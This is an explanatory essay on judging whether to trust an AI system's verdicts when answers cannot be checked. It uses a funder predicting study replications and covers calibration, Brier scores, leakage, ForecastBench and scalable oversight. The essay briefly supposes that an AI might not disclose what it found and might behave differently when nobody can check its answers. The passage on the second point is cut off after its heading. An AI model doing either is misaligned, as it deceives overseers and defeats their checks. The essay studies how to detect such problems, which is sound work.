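# Deciding whether to trust an AI's judgment when the right answer cannot be checked

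## What is missing when there is no ground truth, and what can stand in for it

People now ask AI systems for judgments that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a war will break out within twenty years, whether a piece of research is sound, or whether another AI system is safe to release. People usually learn how far to trust a source by comparing its answers with the ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of that source. Without ground truth, only indirect evidence remains: the system's record on other questions, how consistent its answers are with one another, the opinions of other systems or of people, and whatever researchers can learn about the system itself.

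A hypothetical research funder has a list of 2,000 published findings from psychology, economics and neighbouring fields, and wants to build new programmes on the sound ones. It asks an AI system for the probability that each finding would hold up if other researchers repeated the study on new data. The system returns its estimates within a day. Repeating all the studies would take years, and the funder has to decide now whether to act on the estimates.

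Real projects show the difficulties the funder faces. In SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, 865 researchers assessed claims from 3,900 papers. The work began in 2019 and its main results came out in 2026, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams completed repeat studies for 164 papers, and that 49% of those papers replicated.

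### Four reasons why an answer may be missing

Some answers come too late to guide a decision. A person who must act in 2026 on a forecast about 2050 cannot wait to see whether it was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name slow feedback and the lack of good proxies for long-run outcomes as central difficulties in forecasting catastrophes on the scale of human extinction.

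Other answers cost too much to get. SCORE's 164 papers were about 4% of those it sampled. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) say they want predictions because repeats are expensive and slow, and predictions help people choose which studies are worth repeating. But cost seldom rules out every answer. The funder could probably pay for fifty repeats, perhaps a hundred.

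Some questions can be settled only by observing the harm we want to avoid. There is a definite answer to whether an AI system would misuse control of a power grid, but nobody should give it that control to find out. A forecast of human extinction is the extreme case, because if it came true, nobody would be left to score it.

Finally, people may dispute what would count as right, including how to score whether a finding "held up" when a study was repeated. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria of success to their repeats, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, partly because some criteria fitted only some of the papers. People can also disagree about how to design a repeat. Tyner and colleagues ask whether a new run of a 2009 American study that showed participants President Obama should use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants'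 own country. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found by simulation that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one repeat often provide too little information for a definite verdict under any of the criteria.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warns that loose wording, such as "significant number", can also make it impossible to mark a forecast true or false. Some questions have no agreed test at all. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* contrasts forecast accuracy, which can be scored, with whether a conceptual clarification really clarifies or only satisfies the reader. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sees the same problem in the conceptual parts of AI safety research, where people check work mainly by thinking about it, which is a comparatively weak check.

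Indirect evidence can help when the right answer will arrive late or is expensive or dangerous to obtain, because a right answer still exists even if nobody has observed it. The available evidence differs in each case. When answers are expensive, a few are usually already known, and when they arrive late, there are usually older forecasts whose outcomes are now known. When obtaining the answer is dangerous, only safe substitutes are available, such as a simulated power grid, and the argument then depends mostly on whether results from the simulation apply to the real grid.

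When people dispute the criterion for a right answer, no evidence about the AI system can settle the choice between 28.6% and 74.8%. Somebody has to pick a criterion, and after that the right answer is only late or costly to obtain. If nobody can agree on a criterion, indirect evidence can show at most whether a verdict holds under each of the rival criteria. Testers who skip this step can badly mislead themselves. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that where the reference answers are very uncertain, a real expert may score no better than someone who labels at random.

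The funder chooses the most common criterion, under which a repeat succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would rarely produce) in the same direction as the original. This makes the question answerable but narrower than it looks. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates that a finding in experimental economics that only just reached the usual significance threshold has a 16% chance of reflecting a true effect close to zero. A successful repeat of the same size cuts that chance to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%. The funder's ground truth is therefore the result of the repeat, and even correctly predicting that a repeat will fail would leave largely open whether the effect exists.

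### The basic terms

A judge is the AI system, or sometimes the person, whose verdicts we are deciding whether to rely on. The funder's judge has given 2,000 verdicts, one of which might be 80% for finding number 17.

A label is a recorded correct answer to one question. When a team repeats finding 17, the finding's label is 1 if it holds up and 0 if it fails. Once teams have repeated 100 findings, the funder has 100 labels and lacks the other 1,900.

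Grounding is whatever ties a judge's verdicts to the truth. Those 100 labels are one grounding. Agreement between the judge and four other AI systems on 1,700 findings would be another, but a poor one if all five learned the same mistakes from the same texts. The choice of grounding matters a good deal. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems designed to predict what human experts would say about a claim. The systems matched the spread of expert opinion modestly well but could not tell the claims that replicated from those that did not.

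An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that people use, often with help from AI, to evaluate an AI system's answers. Suppose a second AI writes the strongest objection it can to each of the judge's verdicts, and a statistician spends twenty minutes deciding whether the objection succeeds. This protocol would take about 667 hours for 2,000 findings. Such protocols belong to the field of scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills.

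A judge is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) writes this as P(z = 1 | p̂ = p) ≈ p, where p̂ is the stated probability and z is the label. If the judge gives 80% to 500 findings, for example, about 400 of them should hold up. Calibration is therefore a property of many statements taken together. A single "80%" can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe how uncertain the judge ought to have been. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) calls this the "judge problem". *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean checking an AI against documented reference cases, with no stated probabilities involved, so a reader of test reports should find out which sense the writer intends.

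The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. An answer of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the finding holds up and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. A judge that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

### A calibrated judge can be nearly useless

Vu and Faridani give the standard example. If 30% of studies replicate, a forecaster who assigns 30% to every study is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will. The funder can face the same problem. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 findings would hold up, and compare three possible judges.

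| Judge | What it states | Correct verdicts, taking 50% as the cut-off | Gap between confidence and frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 50% for every finding | no better than a coin toss | none | 0.25 |
| Informative and calibrated | 80% for 1,000 findings, of which 800 hold up; 20% for the rest, of which 200 do | 80% | none | 0.16 |
| Informative but overconfident | 99% and 1% for the same two groups | 80% | 19 points | 0.196 |

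If the funder has money to build on 1,000 findings, it would have to choose blindly with the base-rate judge and would get about 500 sound ones. With either of the other two judges, it would get 800. The overconfident judge is badly calibrated, but it is far more useful than the base-rate judge to a funder who only needs a ranking. A funder who had to decide how much to stake on each finding would be misled by its 99% estimates.

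The Brier score reflects both faults because it equals the uncertainty of the task, minus the resolution (how far the judge separates findings that hold up from those that fail), plus the calibration error. Half the findings are sound, so the uncertainty is 0.25. The two informative judges sort findings into groups whose success rates differ from the average by 0.3, so their resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, which lowers the score to 0.16. Overconfidence of 0.19 then adds 0.19², or 0.036.

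The contest closest to the funder's problem shows how hard it is to beat a constant forecast. In the first round of the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), ten teams submitted automated predictions for 132 claims, and every team did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, all fifteen teams beat the constant forecast in the second round, and 78% of the claims they rated in the top fifth replicated, against 33% in the bottom fifth. In the third round, only eight of fifteen teams beat it. The teams still distinguished claims that replicated from those that didn't nearly as well (61% in the top fifth against 29% in the bottom), but their most confident predictions came true much less often than they had forecast. The organisers suspect that the teams had anchored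 on the earlier rounds, where 52% and 55% of claims replicated, compared with 46% in the third. They also caution that the third round had only 41 scored claims.

Adjusting a judge's scores after the fact can repair their calibration without adding any knowledge. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied AI judges that rated work on occupational tasks and found that recalibrating their scores against workers' own ratings removed almost all the average bias. But the recalibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, which are noisy. For estimating the share of responses that workers would accept, a fitted constant did about as well without a judge.

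A funder who hears that a judge is "well calibrated" should therefore compare its Brier score with that of a simple alternative, which can be stronger than it sounds. Vu and Faridani predicted replications from the original studies' test statistics alone and scored 0.216 on 70 studies, about the same as the 0.220 scored by markets in which academics bet on the results.

### Why a guarantee needs labels

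Could some clever method measure a judge's calibration without any labels? Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves that none can do so reliably in the worst case. The quantity at stake is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. The proof takes two lines:

1. Imagine two worlds in which the judge receives the same questions and gives the same answers with the same confidence, but in one world its calibration error is 0 and in the other it is δ.
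2. A method without labels sees identical evidence in both and so returns the same estimate in both; since the true values lie δ apart, the estimate must be wrong by at least δ/2 in one of them.

Suppose the judge gives each of the 2,000 findings an 80% chance of holding up. If 1,600 hold up, the judge's error is 0; if only 1,000 do, it is 0.30. The funder sees the same numbers in both cases. Estimating the judge's error at 0.15 is off by 0.15 either way, and any other estimate does worse in one of the two cases. Wang also states the limit as a worst-case estimation error of one half, but that requires a judge that could be off by 100 points. A judge that gives 80% throughout can be off by at most 80 points, so the worst-case estimation error is 0.40.

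There are few ways around this argument. More queries to the judge only produce more of the same evidence. A second AI that reads the judge's answers is in the same position, however capable it is, unless someone already has grounds for believing its verdicts, in which case any conclusion about the judge rests on those grounds. Wang shows that access to the judge's internals helps only if it narrows the range of errors the judge could be making. Labels from other questions are not enough by themselves, because using them requires assuming that the judge behaves the same way on both sets of questions.

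Every method without labels therefore adds an assumption, and its conclusions depend on that assumption. Suppose the funder believes, based on SCORE, that between 40% and 60% of its findings would hold up. Then a judge that gives every finding an 80% chance of holding up is overconfident by 20 to 40 points, and the funder can conclude this without repeating any of the studies. The added assumption is that the funder's 2,000 findings resemble SCORE's. Similarly, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adding more judges does not generally make up for missing labels, but that three judges do allow an estimate if each is better than chance and they make their errors independently.

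Such methods can still be useful, because the theorem concerns the worst case and a method whose assumption holds can be accurate. Wang's data show that a model's confidence, which can be measured without labels, can be a useful signal. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, three models were more often right where they were more confident, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Their confidence was a much poorer guide to the size of their calibration error, but the lack of a clear relation is weak evidence because Wang computed that comparison over confidence bands, and some models had few bands. Wang also needed labels to establish that confidence tracked accuracy. The practical danger is that a method still returns a number when its assumption is false, and the user can't tell from the number that anything is wrong.

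### How science reaches truths nobody yet knows

Over centuries, scientists have converged on many truths without an answer key to check their theories against. Researchers in scalable oversight have taken science as a model for AI and identified four mechanisms that might carry over.

Outcomes are the most obvious substitute for ground truth. Some ideas solve real problems or predict the results of experiments, and others do not. Developers can likewise reward AI systems for results that people can check. But many fields advance for long stretches without new experiments, and philosophy hardly uses them at all. A system rewarded for finding the truth may also not tell people what it found, much as a company can make a discovery and keep it secret.

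In peer review, researchers gain status when others in their field approve of their work. An AI trained to satisfy a grader is also rewarded for approval, as is an AI in a debate, an oversight protocol in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. Rewarding approval works well in mathematics, where a proof is easier to check than to find. But approved work can still be unreliable. Reviewers accepted all 2,000 findings on the funder's list, and if SCORE is a guide, about half would fail a repeat. Some critics blame researchers who try one analysis after another until something looks significant. Vu and Faridani attribute the low replication rates mainly to studies with too little statistical power to detect small effects.

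Much progress also comes from people who care about a problem, work on it in good faith for years, and share what they find, including their failures. One could imitate this by letting an AI think about a question for a very long time and then training it on its conclusions. But this assumes that the AI is trying to find the truth, which is part of what one wants to establish about an AI judge.

Lastly, markets let investors who spot a good idea profit before it is proven, so prices signal the idea's value earlier than outcomes would. The counterpart for AI is to score systems on their forecasts and reward arguments that shift those forecasts.

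These mechanisms depend on one another, and mostly on outcomes. Markets eventually have to pay out on something. Judges who are rewarded only for pleasing each other can settle on any shared convention, true or false. A few testable answers may be enough to break such conventions, though this is only a reasonable conjecture so far. If so, fifty repeats would be more useful to the funder than their number suggests, because they would also show which of its other evidence to believe. Philosophy and ethics lack even a few testable answers, so the case for relying on an AI judge there is weak.

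### The groundings and what each assumes

For the target questions, the ones without available answers on which somebody wants to rely on the judge, the following groundings are on offer.

- Known-answer tests compare the judge's verdicts with labels, on the assumption that the labels are right and that the judge has not already seen them.
- An argument from tested questions to target questions extends that record, on the assumption that the judge goes wrong on both in the same ways and about equally often.
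- Consistency checks test whether answers to logically related questions can all be right together; a contradiction proves an error outright, but taking coherence as a sign of truth assumes that the judge's mistakes would show up as contradictions.
- Agreement between several judges supports a verdict on the assumption that they have few shared errors, meaning mistakes that they all make and that their agreement therefore hides.
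- Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other respondents' answers, on the assumption that the truth is what the respondents' answers have in common.
- Human judgment can anchor a verdict where people know part of the answer, on the assumption that they know enough to notice when the judge is wrong.
- Breaking a question into parts, or having two AI systems debate it, brings it within reach of human judgment, on the assumption that sound parts make a sound whole and that a false step is easier to expose than to hide.
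- Evidence about the judge itself, from its training, its written reasoning or its internal workings, supports its verdicts on the assumption that signs of honesty or knowledge which researchers have validated elsewhere mean the same thing on the target questions.

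## Testing the judge on questions with known answers

The most direct way to learn about a judge is to give it a known-answer test, made up of questions that somebody can already answer.

Before asking the first question, the tester has to decide exactly which system to test, including the version of the model, its instructions, its search tools and the number of times it answers each question. Changing any of these can change the result. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting system on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that the average of five runs was more accurate than a single run. On one question, whether a map website would adopt the name "Gulf of America", the runs' probabilities had a standard deviation of 20 points. The funder should also write down in advance its scoring rule and the simple forecast it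 will compare the judge with, because someone who sees the verdicts first can nearly always find a subset on which the judge did well.

### Where the questions can come from

The cheapest labels are results published after the judge's training data ends. If other teams have already repeated 300 of the funder's 2,000 findings and published their results after that date, the funder gets 300 labels without paying for any replications. However, researchers often circulate drafts months before they publish, so the training data may still include some of the results, and a judge with a search engine can find the published paper.

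Specialists sometimes know answers that the funder's staff could not work out. A laboratory may have repeated a study and never written it up, or an economist may know that a well-known data set contains a coding error. If nobody has put such an answer online, the judge is unlikely to have read it. Researchers also use such questions to test human overseers, withholding the answers from them. The funder should ask how the specialist knows the answer. If it is only the specialist's opinion, the test measures agreement with experts, which can be a poor guide to which findings replicate.

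A tester can also manufacture the labels by planting faults. *Known Good, Known Bad* sets out a protocol for this. The tester starts from a case that an expert has verified and makes a copy in which exactly one fact is wrong. The judge sees each version in a separate conversation, so that the correct version reveals false alarms and the altered one reveals missed faults. Each conversation then has three steps:

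1. The tester asks the judge to evaluate the results, in neutral words.
2. The tester says that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, without saying what.
3. The tester asks for a line-by-line check for anything impossible or inconsistent.

A judge that finds the fault only at step 3 can recognise it but would have missed it in ordinary use. If a judge withdraws a correct verdict at step 2, it has given way to pressure, because the remark contained no evidence.

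In a small pilot with the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026, the model caught three of five planted faults in an organic chemistry experiment at step 1 and the other two at step 2. With only five cases, the step 1 result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The transcripts are more informative than the count. In one case, the model noticed that the scale of the experiment was wrong but did not correct the conclusion about which ingredient would run out first, which held only at that scale. Testers should therefore score finding a fault separately from repairing it. The model also raised speculative worries about the correct version, although it got the calculation right. The pilot had only one correct version, too few to estimate how often the model raises false alarms. The pilot's author also scored the transcripts alone, knowing which version each one came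 from.

The funder could take a well-established finding and alter the report so that the sample size no longer fits the statistics. A good judge should flag the mismatch. But an error in the report doesn't mean the finding would fail a repeat, because altering the report doesn't change the effect itself. Planted errors also test only for mistakes the tester thought of.

Forecasts that resolve within weeks are useful because the answer does not exist when the judge replies. Metaculus, a forecasting website, scored 173 AI forecasters on 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The funder's equivalent would be repeats that are already under way with results due soon, though there may be only a few dozen.

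With all four kinds of question, it takes a separate argument to carry the result over to the 1,700 findings that nobody has repeated.

### Reading the result

Suppose the judge's verdicts on the 300 repeated findings fall into three groups.

| Judge's confidence | Findings | Average stated probability | Held up | Share that held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 93% | 102 | 85% |
| Middle | 60 | 55% | 27 | 45% |
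| Low | 120 | 9% | 18 | 15% |

The judge separates strong findings from weak ones well, but it is overconfident in the high group. In that group, 102 of 120 findings held up, which is 85%, with a 95% interval (Wilson's method) of 78% to 90%. The judge's figure of 93% lies outside that interval. If 93% had been right, about 112 findings should have held up, and a result of 102 or fewer would occur less than once in 500 such tests. The judge's figure is most likely about 8 points too high, though anything from 3 to 15 is plausible.

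The judge is probably overconfident at the low end too, where its estimate was 9% and the interval runs from 10% to 22%. In the middle group, the interval runs from 33% to 57%, which is too wide for the funder to tell whether the judge is overconfident.

These intervals assume that the findings are independent. If thirty of the 120 came from a single laboratory with a faulty method, those thirty would tend to fail together, and the intervals would be too narrow.

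### Recalibrating on one half and checking on the other

Once the funder knows how far off the judge's numbers are, it can correct them. The simplest correction replaces each stated probability with the share of findings in its group that held up. This correction will always look perfect on the findings used to calculate it, so the funder has to test it on others.

It shuffles the 300 findings and splits them in two. In the first half, 52 of 60 high-confidence findings held up (87%), as did 13 of 30 in the middle group (43%) and 8 of 60 in the low group (13%). These percentages become the new probabilities. In the second half, 50 of 60, 14 of 30 and 10 of 60 held up. If we treat every finding in a group as having received the group's average probability, the judge's original numbers have a Brier score of 0.168 on the second half and the corrected ones 0.162.

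That gain is small, and its margin of error is about 0.010, so the Brier score alone doesn't prove that the correction helped. The high-confidence group gives clearer evidence. The judge was right on 50 of the 60 findings in that group, which gives an interval of 72% to 91%. This includes the corrected 87% but not the original 93%. Having checked the method, the funder can use all 300 labels for the final correction, and so treat the judge's high-confidence verdicts on the other 1,700 findings as about 85% likely to be right.

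A common alternative, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies by a number a, adds a number b and converts back. With a = 0.71 and b = −0.10, for example, 93% becomes 85%, 55% becomes 51% and 9% becomes 15%. Because the method estimates only two numbers, it needs fewer labels than a correction with many groups. However, a single curve can make forecasts worse when questions come from different sources. Murphy found that it could pull extreme forecasts towards the middle even where the extremes were right, and that a separate b for each source worked better. If findings in economics replicate more often than findings in psychology, the funder may need a separate b for each field.

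Neither correction moves a weaker finding above a stronger one, so the judge's ranking stays much the same.

### How many labels are enough

The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. At an accuracy of 85%, 120 labels give a margin of about 6 points either way. A margin of 2 points would take about 1,200.

Testing very confident claims takes even more labels. Suppose that 30 of the 120 high-confidence verdicts were at 99%, and that all 30 findings held up. That is too few to show that the judge's 99% can be trusted. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and for 30 trials it is about 10%. The funder would need about 300 such verdicts, all correct, before it could put the failure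 rate below 1%.

Wang proves a related limit on detecting miscalibration. If the number of labels multiplied by the judge's error rate is below about 1, no method can detect a calibration error as large as the error rate itself. The threshold is around 100 labels for a judge that is wrong 1% of the time, and around 1,000 for one that is wrong 0.1% of the time. In the example of 30 verdicts at 99%, a judge with a true error rate of 1% would get all 30 right 74% of the time, and a judge with a 2% error rate would do so 55% of the time, so a perfect score barely distinguishes them. Detection only starts to become possible at the threshold, so a careful tester wants several times as many labels.

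Better judges are harder to audit because they make fewer of the mistakes that auditors learn from. Comparisons between judges have the same problem. Wang examined 64 published accuracy gaps between pairs of models, most of them now old, and found that 23% of the gaps were too small, or nearly too small, to distinguish from noise.

The funder can estimate the judge's calibration more accurately by choosing which findings to label. With randomly chosen questions, the error in the estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many. Wang shows that choosing questions by the judge's stated confidence reduces this to four times as many. The tester first labels questions at a range of confidence levels to learn whether the judge is overconfident or underconfident at each. The tester then uses the remaining labels to measure the gap between confidence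 and accuracy at the levels where its direction is clear. On MMLU, with 2,000 labels chosen this way, the estimates for three models were off by less than one percentage point.

This works only if the tester can get labels on demand, as the funder can when it pays for new repeats. If it can pay for 80, it might use most of them on findings in the range where its decisions are close, say between 70% and 95%. Within each range it should still pick findings at random, because results from the ones staff find interesting might not apply to the rest.

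### When the judge has already seen the answers

The judge may instead have gotten all 30 of its 99% verdicts right because it had read the results. Of the other 90 high-confidence findings, 72 held up, or 80%, while the judge's stated confidence in them averaged 91%. If so, the leaked answers would have hidden part of its overconfidence, and the funder would have applied the wrong correction to findings whose results nobody can leak.

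Any test on past events can leak the answer. The outcome may be in the judge's training data, or a search may return a page updated after the event. If the tester writes the question after the event, the question itself can give the answer away, since people are more likely to ask about a merger that went ahead than about one nobody proposed.

Murphy shows what a serious defence involves. The test used events from after the models' training data ended, and the system then had four layers of protection against finding the outcome by search:

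- The search engine returned only pages dated before the forecast.
- A second language model read the results and removed any that gave away the outcome.
- The tools that fetched data series cut them off at the forecast date.
- The system could not open the websites that announce the outcomes.

An audit afterwards put the leakage that still got through at 1.5%.

Murphy also measured how much leakage could affect scores by deliberately giving the system information from after the forecast date. On questions taken from prediction markets, its Brier score fell from about 0.025 to about 0.008, with the market price available in both cases. The future information removed roughly two thirds of the remaining error, so a leaky test can show a large gain in skill where there is none.

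The funder can look for leakage in simpler ways. It can turn off search and ask the judge whether anyone has repeated finding 17 and what happened. It can read the log of pages the judge opened. It can also compare the judge's accuracy on results published before and after its training data ends. A sharp drop on the later results suggests that the judge remembered the earlier ones, although the later findings might just be harder. Telling the judge to ignore any results it knows doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can check whether it did.

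### How well calibrated current models are

The evidence from forecasting is fairly good. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report asking the makers of leading AI forecasters about their methods in January 2026. One company, Cassi, said it no longer corrected its system's probabilities because current models were already broadly well calibrated. Cassi was describing its own product, but Murphy similarly found that recalibrating the full system, which could search the web, made no significant difference.

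When Murphy gave the same underlying model a base rate for each type of question but no search tools, its forecasts on data series got worse. Recalibration recovered much of the loss. The model had apparently relied on a base rate that did not fit the particular question and that it could not check.

The record is more mixed outside news and markets, as the overconfident entries in the latest replication contest showed. Wang tested older models on exam questions and found a few cases in which confidence and accuracy differed by more than 60 points on average. Wang measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which may differ from the confidence a model states in words. Good calibration on news events is therefore weak evidence for trusting a judge's 93% on a psychology experiment, and the funder's own 300 labels are better evidence than any of these studies.

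### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the argument over it shows how much the results of a known-answer test depend on its design. Each round has 500 questions about the future. Half are "dataset" questions about series such as share prices, and half are "market" questions about events for which prediction platforms already publish a probability. The AI forecasters are compared with the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, who answered one round in July 2024.

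AI systems have quickly narrowed the gap with superforecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model. By January 2026 the gap was 0.017, and Bastani and colleagues projected that it would close in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

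The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed, or nearly closed, in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-values for a difference were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary table of dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above them.

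A high p-value shows only that the data could not distinguish two forecasters, not that they are equally good. The Institute acknowledged this and said the results fitted parity better than AI superiority. It also warned that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that grows less reliable with time, and announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim a week later. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are worth considering. One objection is that the human baseline dates from 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's teams discuss and revise theirs, and research on earlier tournaments found that teams beat individuals. So the result shows at most parity with individual superforecasters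 under the 2024 conditions.

Good Judgment also objected to the questions. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data, which the Institute agrees suits AI, but some market questions are hardly different, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant who said that, with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by luck. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blog post that prompted the Institute's report, also says the answer depends on the topic, with a best guess that AI systems were very slightly ahead in finance and humans very slightly ahead elsewhere.

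The most serious criticism is that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on market questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Cassi's method includes a step in which a model reviews any forecast that differs a lot from the price. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the gap that then separated the best systems from the superforecasters. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but, by its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers.

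*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares entries on ForecastBench's market questions with a forecaster who copies the market price. ForecastBench sets the difficulty of a market question equal to the market's own squared error, so a forecaster who matches the market price on the day forecasts are due gets an adjusted score of exactly zero. Of 527 AI and human entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than that, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. This comparison is slightly unfair because the price in the prompt was ten days older than the price used for scoring, so an entry that copied its prompt exactly would also have scored worse than zero. Even against the older price, 75% of leaderboard entries did no better than copying it would have.

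Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. The humans had also seen the market prices, so copying those prices does not explain why the AI system matched them. The achievement is smaller, however, because both started from a good forecast and improved it slightly. About half of the market questions had a price within 5 points of 0 or 100%, which left little to add. Dominus also checked whether the humans had faced a harder or easier mix of market questions, and found that correcting for this changed their score by only 0.0006.

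Metaculus runs a tournament that answers some of these objections better than ForecastBench can. It gives ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI systems the same new questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts so the systems cannot copy them. It picks the AI team by results on a separate set of questions, which removes most of the luck from the selection. On its scale, where zero means equal accuracy, the AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest score at −0.26, which is indistinguishable from a tie. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's professionals as winning by a large margin, which was true of most earlier rounds but not of spring or summer 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

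The best AI forecasters therefore perform about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, and this conclusion no longer depends on a baseline from 2024. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody has yet shown the same for conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

The results without market prices matter most to the funder, because no market has priced its 2,000 findings. ForecastBench scores forecasts as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a constant forecast of 50% gets 50 and a perfect forecaster gets 100. Dominus found that the Institute's own baseline models, which have no search tools, averaged 68.1 on market questions when they were given the price and 51.5 when they were not, barely better than the constant forecast. Murphy's newer system, which could search, scored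 77.1 without the price on its own set of market questions, compared with 81.5 for the price alone and 84.2 for the two together. A modern system with search can thus forecast fairly well without market prices, but much of the accuracy in the headline comparisons came from those prices, which the funder's judge will not have.

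## Arguing from tested questions to untested ones

A test score describes the questions in the test. Anyone who relies on it elsewhere is arguing that because the judge did well on the tested questions, it will do about as well on the target questions. That argument needs three things to be true:

- The two sets contain the same mix of questions, or the tester has corrected for the difference.
- Within each kind of question, the judge is as accurate on the target questions as on the tested ones.
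- The judge does not behave differently when nobody can check its answers.

Correcting the mix requires no new labels, because the tester only has to count the target questions of each kind. The other two conditions depend on the missing answers, so the tester can gather evidence for them but cannot confirm them.

### Correcting for a different mix

The funder's judge gave a confident verdict, high or low, on 240 of the 300 repeated findings, and 204 of those verdicts (85%) were right. Suppose economics is easier for the judge than psychology, and the untested findings contain far more psychology.

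| Field | Tested verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Share of test | Share of target questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 144 | 129 | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Psychology | 96 | 75 | 78% | 40% | 80% |

To reweight the result, the funder multiplies the accuracy in each field by that field's share of the target questions and adds up the products. The test mix gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 78% = 85%, and the target mix gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 78% = 80%. The margin of error also grows, from under 5 points to nearly 7, because most of the weight is now on the field with fewer labels.

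The comparison with a constant forecast also matters within each field. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this comparison for AI models on 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, covering nine domains. If 88% of the tested economics findings held up, a judge that said yes to everything would be right 88% of the time, so an accuracy of 90% would show little skill. That accuracy would also fall quickly if fewer of the untested economics findings were sound.

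Reweighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. Researchers do not choose at random which studies to repeat. They may prefer famous findings, cheap experiments or results they already doubt. The judge may have read more about famous findings, in which case it will do worse on obscure ones in the same field, and weighting by field will not reveal this. The funder can also weight by age, sample size and number of citations, but each further split leaves fewer labels in each group. If no one has repeated a field trial that lasted several years, the funder has no measured accuracy for such trials to reweight.

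The funder can work out how large a hidden difference would have to be to matter. If the funder needs the judge to be right 75% of the time, accuracy on the untested psychology findings can drop from 78% to about 71% before the plan fails. A 7-point gap between famous and obscure findings is easy to imagine, so the funder should not treat the 80% as safe.

The funder can avoid this problem by drawing findings at random from the untested 1,700 and paying to have them repeated. Because the sample comes from the target questions, the tested findings differ from the rest only by sampling error. This method isn't available when the answer is decades away or dangerous to obtain.

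### Behaviour when the answer cannot be checked

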